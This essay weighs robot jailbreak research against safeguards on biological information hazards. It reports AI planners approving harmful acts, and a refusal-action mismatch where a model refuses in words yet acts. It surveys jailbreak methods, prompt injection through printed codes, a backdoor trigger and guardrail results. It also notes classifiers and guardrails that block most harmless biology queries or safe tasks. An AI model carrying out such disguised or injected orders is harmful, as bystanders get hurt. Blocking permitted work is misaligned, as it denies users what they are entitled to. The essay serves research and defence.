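# How much safety effort robot jailbreak research deserves compared with safeguards on dangerous information

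## What are robot jailbreaks and information-hazard safeguards, and what effort do they compete for?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much effort to spend studying attacks that make AI-controlled robots do harm. Some see these attacks as physical, immediate and ignored. Others reply that such an attack usually threatens only the people near one machine, whereas instructions from an AI model for making a biological weapon could help someone kill thousands.

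Both worries start from a jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model to do something its safety training or rules should have prevented. Jailbreaking a chatbot produces text, while jailbreaking a robot produces a physical action. One such action normally causes bounded harm, such as an injury or a crash, which is limited to what one machine can do in one place on one occasion. Catastrophic harm means harm above a threshold that ranges from about 50 casualties to thousands, depending on the rule. A robot attack comes closest to that scale through fleet compromise, where a single attack or flaw affects many robots at once because they share software, a model or a control server.

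Researchers can consider robot attacks urgent without considering them catastrophic. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe an "alarming policy vacuum" around robots that run on modern AI and ask policymakers to act soon. Alexander Robey had previously led the best-known early study of robot jailbreaks, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), in which he and his colleagues wrote that the technology did not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk.

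### How a language model controls a robot

Most robots still repeat a programmed routine or follow a human operator. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can replace the routine in two ways.

In the older design, the language model is a planner. Engineers give it a list of ready-made skills, such as walking to a point or picking up an object, which it can call through a programming interface (API). The model reads an instruction and either chooses skills in order or writes a short program that calls them. Conventional control software then runs the motors. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give as early examples SayCan, a planner, and Code as Policies, which writes robot programs. Later planners also take in feedback from the surroundings after each step, and some keep a memory or work with other agents, according to *Benchmarking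 Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026).

Here the jailbreak enters through a typed or spoken prompt, and the robot's model may be an ordinary commercial one. Robey and colleagues attacked a wheeled Clearpath Jackal that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that took voice commands through GPT-3.5. The attacker doesn't need to be able to alter the model. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) likewise defines the attack as a crafted instruction to a robot already in service whose underlying model stays the same.

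After getting past the model's refusal, a robot jailbreak must also produce a valid series of commands that the robot's interface accepts and its body can perform, which *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) calls "policy executability". Robey and colleagues found that a method built for chatbots often failed to do this because it tended to produce fiction, or code that called functions the robot did not have. Their method, RoboPAIR, tests for executable code as well as harmful intent. This difference affects how to interpret the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that produce the forbidden output or action. A study that counts harmful plans as successes will report a higher rate than one that counts only robot actions.

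A planner outputs its plan in words or code that defenders can inspect, so engineers can place a guardrail between the plan and the motors. A guardrail is a separate check that blocks unsafe output before it takes effect.

The newer design does away with much of that readable middle step. A robot foundation model is a large general-purpose model that turns instructions and camera images into robot actions, and the main kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Li, Yin and colleagues describe three parts. A visual encoder converts camera images into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the motion. In mathematical terms the whole model is a probability distribution over the next action,

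π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l),

where aₜ is the action at time t, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far (camera images and, in some systems, readings from the robot's joints), and l is the instruction in words. RT-2, the model that Li, Yin and colleagues treat as the turning point, sorts continuous motor signals into a fixed set of bins and predicts the next bin much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Other VLA models output continuous movements, or a short run of future movements in one go. Developers train most of them by imitation, adjusting the model until it gives high probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations. One shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot.

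An attacker can target a VLA model through the camera image as well as the instruction. Because the model contains a language model, it also has the weaknesses of chatbots. The malicious text need not look malicious. *Safe Task Completion* describes an attack in which added text steers the robot to a motion of the attacker's choosing, but the prompt doesn't mention harm, so a filter that searches for dangerous requests would miss it.

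Jailbreaks are one kind of attack on robots. Others include jamming a robot's sensors and planting a hidden trigger in its training data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500 papers by the part of the system under attack. It puts sensor attacks under perception and jailbreaks under planning, where the danger is that the robot carries out prohibited actions.

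The latest systems combine the two designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's current system, in which a reasoning model talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes, and calls a VLA model to move the robot's body. A jailbreak could target either model. The company's new benchmark measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls.

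Google DeepMind also offers a smaller VLA model that runs on the robot itself, without a network. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists the output as "robot actions as numerical values" and notes that a model that produces no text carries less of the usual risk of harmful content. The card recommends that developers put a reasoning model above the VLA model to judge whether a task is safe, and collision avoidance, force control and hardware protections below it. A developer who omits the reasoning model would therefore lose the layer meant to check whether the robot should do the task.

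### Information hazards and the layers around a hosted model

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives the standard definition of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is the leading example. An idea can be a hazard even without the details, and so can drawing attention to the most potent of the facts that are already public.

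Bostrom sets aside one case that happens to mark the border with robotics. A dictator's order to invade a country does great harm, but it does so as a command, and Bostrom does not count it. A robot jailbreak is on the same side of that line. The attacker's words work as an order to a machine, and nobody has to learn anything. (Publishing the method of a robot jailbreak is another matter. Robey and colleagues conceded that their findings could enable physical harm, and gave reasons for releasing them anyway.)

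AI developers usually work with a narrower notion, uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the AI than with other available tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in a 2026 draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have helped an attacker a great deal if no other tool could find it. Today the same answer would give no uplift, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same test, someone who could do the same damage by hand, or with a drone from a shop, gains little from taking over a robot dog.

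Information-hazard safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving out dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the safeguards on its hosted models, which customers access through servers rather than run themselves. A usage policy forbids weapons work, and training teaches the model to refuse it. Smaller AI systems called classifiers read inputs and outputs in real time and block information that a weapon-maker would need. Staff can exempt researchers with a legitimate need after vetting them by hand. They can also investigate patterns of violations and act against accounts.

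Other safeguards operate outside the conversation. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 outside hackers take part each month. They are allowed to test against only eight questions, all on harmful biology. Contractors search the dark web for jailbreaks on sale and for leaked access keys. A security team guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifier. The company gave less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact because it had not found the results actionable enough.

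Safeguards on dangerous information also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August revision cut these diversions by about 85%, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

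Most of these safeguards work because each request passes through the developer's computers. A robot that runs its model locally has no such checkpoint unless its maker builds one in, and if the robot is offline, the developer has no live account to suspend. Google DeepMind keeps some control by releasing its on-device model only to trusted testers. For robots in general, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safety to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together help prevent accidents. Of the three, only semantic safety involves work much like that done to make chatbots safe.

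### Which kinds of effort can move

How to divide effort depends on marginal value, which is the harm prevented by the next unit of money or work, not the average across all units so far. One more engineer may add little to a program that has already done a great deal of good, and a neglected program may have useful work for only one. Comparing marginal values only helps when someone can move money or work between programs, which is often impossible.

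Research grants mostly can't be moved between robot jailbreak research and safeguards on dangerous information. Robey and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, through institutes for data science and for optimization, and an Army Research Laboratory alliance on distributed intelligent systems. If the team hadn't studied robots, that money would probably have paid for other work in robotics or machine learning. It is hard to see how any of it would have gone to a classifier for biology questions, since robotics grants seldom come out of biosecurity budgets. But a funder that covers all of AI safety may use the same budget for proposals on robot guardrails and on biological misuse.

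Regulators' attention is split in a similar way. Machinery inspectors who certify robot arms and biosecurity officials who review biology classifiers cannot do each other's jobs. Legislators and the small staffs who write rules for advanced AI can shift their time more easily, but it does not always go to the largest harm. Perlo and colleagues expect that a widely publicized breakthrough or threat could quickly push robots up the agenda. They also warn that more rules can make things worse, since the European Union's AI Act and its machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways.

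Researchers can move between the two fields, within limits. Before they turned to robots, Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas helped write PAIR, the chatbot attack on which RoboPAIR builds, and SmoothLLM, a defense for chatbots. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have used PAIR to stress test their models. People with that background could spend next year on robots or on weapons questions. A virologist who writes test questions could not easily swap with an engineer who sets force limits for a robot arm. Li, Yin and colleagues find the literature scattered across robot learning, adversarial machine learning, AI alignment and autonomous systems, with limited exchange between them, so even specialists in neighboring fields may need time to catch up.

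The two kinds of work compete most directly inside an AI company, especially for its red team, the people who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses. Google DeepMind builds both chatbots and robot models. If the same people test both, a week spent on the robot's planner leaves less time to test the chatbot's answers about pathogens. A company that sells no robots may face the same choice if its models are used in other companies' robots, as OpenAI's were for planning in the Jackal and the Go2. Robey and colleagues saw a gap here, because the model's developer may not want to retrain a large model for one robot, and the robot's maker, which uses the model through an API, may lack the means to do it.

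Some safety work, such as making language models harder to jailbreak in general, helps with both robot jailbreaks and dangerous information. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its robot reasoning model complies with the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its general-purpose models, which suggests that chatbot safety training largely carries over to a robot planner. However, that result covers only what the model writes, and whether an action is harmful depends on the surroundings. Robey and colleagues note that an order to deliver a bomb is dangerous only if the robot has one on its back. The two fields compete for effort when a team must decide whether its next hire will refine a pathogen classifier or build a guardrail that checks what the robot is carrying.

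## What have attacks on robots achieved, and how well do defences work?

In 2024, Robey and colleagues tried the RoboPAIR attack on three systems, and one of them, a commercial robot dog, physically did what they asked. They chose systems that varied in how much an attacker knows about them. Dolphins, a self-driving language model from Nvidia, is open source, so an attacker can inspect all of it. With the wheeled Jackal robot, the attacker knew the system's design and the planner's standing instructions, but the planner could move the robot only through a fixed interface. Unitree keeps the software of its Go2 robot dog private, so the attacker could only talk to the robot.

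The team wrote seven harmful tasks for each system and tried each task five times, so each method had 35 attempts per system. Dolphins received short clips of real traffic, and an attempt succeeded if the model produced a plan to do something harmful, such as hit a bus, drive off a bridge or go through a crosswalk full of people. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a task list that included blocking an emergency exit, knocking shelves onto a person, spying on people, colliding with someone and finding the worst place for a bomb. On the Go2, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot dog carried out the action.

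RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on each of the three systems. Plain requests for the same acts succeeded only five times on Dolphins, once on the Jackal and three times on the Go2. But two simple methods without automated search worked almost as well as RoboPAIR, succeeding in at least 30 of the 35 attempts on every system. Robey and colleagues concluded that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", since even a thinly disguised request gets through.

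The actions themselves were tame. To "deliver a bomb", the dog walked a meter and sat down, with no bomb on its back. The most worrying result for a bystander would be that the researchers got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into anything in its path. The damage depends largely on what the dog carries. Police and combatants in war zones have used the Go2, and people have fitted it with guns and flamethrowers.

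### Attacks since RoboPAIR

BadRobot, which Hangtao Zhang and colleagues also published in 2024, is a set of three attacks. One places a harmful order in an invented context. Another, conceptual deception, rewrites the order so that it sounds ordinary. The third exploits the fact that a model can refuse in words and still output the action. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider this mismatch BadRobot's main lesson in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*.

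Two teams re-ran these attacks in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* measured how often the harm, such as a fire, electric shock or poisoning, actually occurred in a simulated household run by GPT-4o. The invented context produced the harm in 55% of attempts, RoboPAIR in 50%, the mismatch attack in 48% and conceptual deception in 32%.

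Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, found the opposite order. Their benchmark, released in May, covers 18 kinds of harm drawn from industrial safety standards, accident reports and Asimov's laws of robotics. It pairs each of 590 images with one harmful and one harmless instruction that a robot could follow in that scene, and the model must answer whether to go ahead. Under conceptual deception, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 approved 94% to 99% of harmful instructions on four of the six image sets, and 37% and 29% on the other two. RoboPAIR's success rate ranged from 17% to 81%. The other two BadRobot attacks never reached 50%.

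Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict, but the studies also measured different things. Yeke and colleagues counted how often a model agreed to an order, and no robot moved. An order in harmless wording gets past a model easily, but it may also lose some of the detail that the harm requires. The simulator's figures are more relevant to how many people robots might hurt. However, the unguarded household agent finished only 65% of its safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the agent was not capable enough, and a more capable planner would fail less.

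Without any attack, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 refused 88% of the harmful instructions in RoboJailBench, and four general-purpose models refused between 94% and 98%. So the models refuse most openly harmful orders when given a view of the scene, and are vulnerable mainly to disguised ones.

In 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues adapted chatbot jailbreaks to vision-language-action models. They found that text added once, at the start of a task, could steer a model to any action in its range, and that the effect often lasted over many later steps. The worst outcome is the harm one robot arm can do to a person next to it. In their survey of these models, Li and colleagues also describe printed patches that mislead the camera and attacks that make a robot freeze. They warn that a single error can grow over a long sequence of movements, because each movement changes what the robot sees next.

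Some tests needed no jailbreak. Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham gave popular language models everyday scenarios, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, and then asked for harmful acts, either openly or by implication. They based the requests on research and FBI reports about technology-based abuse, such as stalking with tracking tags. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, which people who rely on these aids compare to breaking their leg. Several also called it acceptable or feasible for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers or to photograph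 someone in the shower.

These results cover only what the models approved, since no robot carried it out, and approval rates for each model would be more informative than the fact that all of them failed once. Still, the victims here are the most plausible in the literature, because an abusive partner already has access to the home and the robot and needs no skill in attacking AI. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, reports that the researchers want regular risk assessments before AI systems control real robots, and independent safety certification like that used in aviation and medicine.

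In the most recent demonstration, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a real robot dog, a Unitree Go2, behave aggressively without breaking into its controller, stealing a password or changing its software. The team gave it instructions through its ordinary camera and microphone. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes a printed code with instructions to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. The article reports only that the dog's behavior changed noticeably after it read the code, although the headline says it attacked a person. The article gives no success rate and mentions no injury.

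BT6's attack worked with both Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and the newer 2.0. Anyone who can speak near the robot or put a sign in front of it can try the attack, not just the robot's user. BT6 found that the robot may then ignore its real operator's next instructions or delay following them. In similar academic work, a team at UC Santa Cruz used misleading text on signs and posters to hijack the decisions of autonomous systems.

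Computer scientists at Binghamton University planted a hidden trigger in a language model that made a fruit-slicing robot cut a replica of a human hand instead of an apple when the trigger word came up. This related kind of attack is a backdoor rather than a jailbreak, because the attacker has to tamper with the model beforehand. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) also describes a defense designed by the same team, which uses a language model to catch the altered plan before the robot acts.

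The table lists the worst harm in each test. The last column is a rough estimate based on the set-up, assuming the attack worked once, on one machine.

| Test | Did a real robot move? | Worst harm shown or simulated | People within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, Dolphins | No, the model only wrote plans | Hitting a bus or a crowded crosswalk | Several, possibly dozens |
| Robey and colleagues, Jackal and Go2 | Yes | Collision; choosing a place for an imaginary bomb | One or two, unless the robot carries a weapon |
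| *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails*, with BadRobot and RoboPAIR | No, simulator | Fire, electric shock or poisoning at home | One household |
| Yeke and colleagues | No, still images | Approval to misuse hazardous materials | Those in the scene |
| King's College London | No, model outputs | Approval to remove a mobility aid or threaten with a knife | One victim, or a few office workers |
| Antipov, on BT6 | Yes | Aggressive behavior; an order to run at a person and jump | One |
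| DeGeurin, on the backdoor | Yes | Cutting a model hand | One |

Only the car and the bomb could hurt many people at once, and the danger in each case comes from the vehicle or the explosive. Attacks on many robots at once have so far relied on ordinary software flaws, such as the Bluetooth weakness described in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, which lets an attack spread from one robot to the next.

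### Injuries outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a robot jailbreak injuring anyone outside a test.

Robots do hurt people, but by accident. Yeke and colleagues' list of harms draws on a study of 14 years of US data on robotic surgery, a report on injuries in Amazon's warehouses, a lawsuit blaming a factory robot for a Michigan woman's death, and a Tesla worker's claim of being knocked unconscious by a robot. The first three were reported before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot jailbreak could not have caused them.

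The absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because few robots take orders from a language model today, and fewer still are strong enough to injure someone badly. An accident investigator might also attribute a collision to a malfunction without reading the robot's prompts. But the growing number of attack papers is no evidence that attacks are happening. Liu and colleagues note that the counts in their own survey measure how much attention researchers pay to a weakness, not how often anyone exploits it. Nobody can currently estimate the real-world rate of robot jailbreaks, so any comparison with other harms has to rest on forecasts.

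### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard is the best-documented defense, and it comes largely from the team behind RoboPAIR. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a general rule such as "do not harm anyone" contains no information about the room a robot is in. RoboGuard turns such rules into specific prohibitions for the current scene and checks every plan against them.

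Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a few rules in plain English and a list of the commands the robot can execute. The three rules in the experiments were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone and stay away from hazardous areas. While the robot works, it uses its sensors to update a map. The map is a graph of places and objects that shows which places connect and which objects the robot can reach from each place.

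A second language model, separate from the planner, then reads the rules and the map. It never sees what the user typed, so an attacker has no direct way to talk it round. It takes the rules one at a time, reasons about what each would require here, and writes the answer in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. Suppose the map shows a person and a doorway. The rule against harm might give

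G(¬goto(person)),

where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never drive to the person. To keep the doorway clear, the model might write

G(goto(doorway) → F(¬goto(doorway))),

where F means "at some later point". The robot may go to the doorway, but it must then leave. RoboGuard joins the separate requirements into one,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

which holds only if every one of them holds.

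The remaining steps don't require a language model's judgment. RoboGuard translates the planner's proposal into a sequence of actions in the same vocabulary. It then converts φ_safe into a simple state machine, feeds in the actions one by one, and checks whether the machine ends in an acceptable state. If it does, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behavior that satisfies φ_safe.

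The simulated tests used the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR study, each worded ten ways, in three environments. RoboPAIR got unsafe plans through in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and the guarded robot still completed all of its safe tasks. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings and adapt to them succeeded 5.2% of the time. In tests of 35 harmful requests on a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 100% to zero.

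One trial on the real robot shows why the map must stay current. The team told the Jackal to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody yet, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. As soon as the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new prohibition and stopped the approach.

RoboGuard's mathematical guarantee covers only the step from φ_safe to the robot's behavior. If the second language model omits a hazard, the state machine will enforce an incomplete list. Ravichandran and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing the model's step-by-step reasoning, which raised RoboPAIR's success rate in one environment from 4.3% to 12.8%. The rate reached 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random. A false map would similarly weaken the defence, and the sensory attacks at Black Hat suggest that an attacker could supply one.

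### Guardrails in other people's tests

A defense usually looks best when its inventors test it, since they know which attacks it has to stop. The October 2026 guardrail benchmark tested RoboGuard and five other guardrails on the same simulated household agent against RoboPAIR, the three BadRobot attacks and one other automated attack. It used 300 harmful tasks, and 300 safe ones to measure how much each guardrail interfered with harmless work.

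With no guardrail, the attacks led to the intended harm 47.7% of the time on average. RoboGuard reduced that to 23.9%. Halving that rate is useful, but it is far less than the reduction of more than 97% in the original experiments. RoboGuard also made the agent almost three times slower on safe tasks.

Yeke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using their still images. RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31% on the image set they had built, but it made no difference to conceptual deception on any of the six sets. One cause they found is that translating an instruction into robot commands can drop words like "boiling" or "violently", so a command to pour water looks the same whether or not the water will scald someone. The new settings may also explain part of the shortfall, since RoboGuard needs rules and a map that its inventors had prepared for their own robot.

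RoboSafe, which checks each small action just before the robot performs it, gave the strongest protection in the October benchmark, reducing the rate of harm to 5.8%. But it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the agent completed only 11% of its safe tasks, too few for the robot to be useful. AgentSpec, which relies on fixed rules, barely interfered with ordinary work but still allowed harm in 35.6% of attacks.

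The best overall score went to Llama Guard 3 Vision, a classifier that Meta designed for conversations with chatbots about images. When it read only the text of the instruction, harm fell to 20.1%, with 2.7% of safe instructions blocked and practically no delay. So a general filter that a manufacturer can simply plug in did slightly better than RoboGuard, at a fraction of the cost. (How far chatbot safeguards carry over to robots in general is a matter of dispute among researchers.)

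The benchmark's most discouraging result is that both classifiers that could take an image did worse with one. When Llama Guard checked plans from text alone, 21% of attacks led to harm, compared with 34% when it also had an image of the room. The study suggests that a picture full of harmless household objects makes the classifier more likely to judge a plan safe. Adding a camera feed to a chatbot filter is therefore not yet enough to provide the context-sensitive check that robots need.

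Both planners in that benchmark, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, are well behind the best models of late 2026. The guardrails ranked in the same order on both, which suggests that the ranking may hold for other planners, but the absolute rates could be quite different on a current robot.

### How tractable the problem looks

For robots that work from a readable plan, jailbreaks look about as tractable as chatbot jailbreaks were a few years ago. Easy measures remove more than half of the harm, and the rest is hard to remove. Partial success is more valuable here than it would be against a catastrophe, because if each successful attack injures one or two people, a filter that stops half of the attacks prevents about half of the injuries.

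The remaining half is hard to eliminate, partly for reasons that better filters won't fix. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that a plan can make sense in words and still be dangerous, because words leave out force, friction and timing. The same movement can be safe in one position and harmful in another, and a series of steps that are each safe can together cause an accident. If they are right, a guardrail that reads plans can't catch every dangerous one, however good its language model is. Defences would also need limits on speed and force that apply regardless of the plan.

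Vision-language-action models are harder to protect because they often produce no plan for RoboGuard to check. Ravichandran and colleagues say these models will need their own guardrails. Li and colleagues also point out that some dangerous situations unfold in milliseconds, while RoboSafe's checks took about 23 seconds in total on an average household task.

Plenty of work remains for more researchers to do. Liu and colleagues found 58 attack studies and 61 defense studies up to mid-August 2026, a small number for a subject that covers driving, drones, factories and homes. Attack papers focus on cameras and action commands. Few people have studied a robot's long-term memory, its network connections, or the trust between robots that work together.

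Another study of whether the Go2 will obey a disguised order would add much less. Robey and colleagues shared their findings, including a draft of the paper, with Unitree before publishing them in 2024. In 2026 BT6 still found a command in the Go2's firmware that turns off obstacle avoidance. A manufacturer needs no new research to keep the language model from using such a command, so at least part of the problem now depends on getting companies to apply what researchers have already told them.

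## How much mass harm do safeguards on dangerous information prevent?

A biological weapon could kill far more people than any robot tested so far, but a chatbot can supply only part of what an attacker needs to make the weapon. The value of the safeguards depends on how large that part is. There is no publicly confirmed attack with a biological weapon made with a chatbot's help, so the evidence comes from laboratory trials, company tests and forecasts.

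### The links in the chain

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to get through six stages. The attacker needs the intent, the knowledge of what to make and how, the materials, the laboratory skill to follow the instructions, the capacity to produce enough, and a way to release it. If one stage fails, so does the attack, which makes the chance of success a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

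where each p is the chance of getting through one stage after getting through the ones before it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding good instructions in a library and a 5% chance of carrying them out. A chatbot that made the instructions perfect would raise the overall chance by only about a tenth. A chatbot that raised the 5% to 10% would double it.

Chatbots can affect most of the chain to some degree. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), from an association of large AI developers, recommends testing whether a model can help someone think up a weapon, acquire materials, fix a failing protocol or plan a release. It also warns that information alone may not get anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials. Some barriers don't depend on AI, such as DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check their customers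 and the sequences they request. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get around this screening. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and the company doubts that even a high score would mean a working virus.

Safeguards can't remove a user's harmful intent, though account monitoring sometimes reveals it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, unnamed users had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request concerned making a virus more harmful. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying only that the use "could support" weapons development.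 The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes further and describes researchers who used the models to develop such weapons.

The cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, but they involve scientists, who may already have the laboratory skill that most people lack. Most public research on uplift has focused on novices.

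### What novices achieved in a laboratory

For years the public evidence consisted mainly of written tests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, judged the existing studies to be early, often speculative, or weak in method. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in which people did hands-on biology work.

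The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Without being taught the methods, participants had to work out what to do and which supplies to request for five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless.

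The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

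The other results mostly favor the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So models of that period probably helped novices a little, and are unlikely to have tripled their chances of success.

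The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and a novice would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The organizers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project, so even the 5% who succeeded did not show that they could complete the whole process.

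One of the models was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic turned on its stronger weapons safeguards when it released that model in May 2025, and described the decision as precautionary. The trial suggests that the classifiers on models of that generation withheld rather little from novices, although they may have withheld more from people with training.

The trial is a weaker guide to models of late 2026. GPT-5, the biggest addition during the study, arrived about two weeks before it ended. Newer models are likely to make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues point to specialized biology systems that already handle DNA sequences much better. Users have also become more practiced. Trouble with sterile technique may persist longer, since better answers don't improve manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. For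 current models, the result is best read as a rough lower limit on how much AI helps a novice.

### What the newest models can do

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has done so, so it applies the protections as a precaution. With these protections, Anthropic rates the remaining catastrophic risk as "low, but still not negligible".

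Results on written tests look more alarming than results from attempts at misuse. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while human experts averaged 22%. Biology experts who spent time trying to misuse the same model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a weapon with the model, and reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible.

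Part of the reason is that Mythos 5.1 gave overconfident answers. They understated practical obstacles until someone challenged them, and some of the figures were guesses. People who knew enough caught these errors, while others built on them. Hong and colleagues suspected the same problem among their novices. If so, the safeguards most hold back people with enough training to tell a good answer from a bad one, rather than beginners or world experts.

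It has become harder to rule out that models have reached the higher threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged the model to be below that threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold too. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of scientists had 16 hours to tackle a research problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, and that the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

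Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed it, and doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the decision on the previous model depended heavily on tests run by people. Such tests measure things that a multiple-choice score misses, but they are slow and involve so few participants that a small group's opinions can decide the outcome. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, one gave it a zero and two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

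### What forecasters make of the risk

To estimate how many deaths a model's abilities could cause, someone has to estimate how often people would try to use those abilities and succeed. The largest survey of expert views is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

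The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a different scenario, where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the forecast risk is 1.25%. It falls to 0.4% if AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks and the law also requires DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Because the 0.4% figure assumes both safeguards, the forecast doesn't isolate the effect of jailbreak protection.

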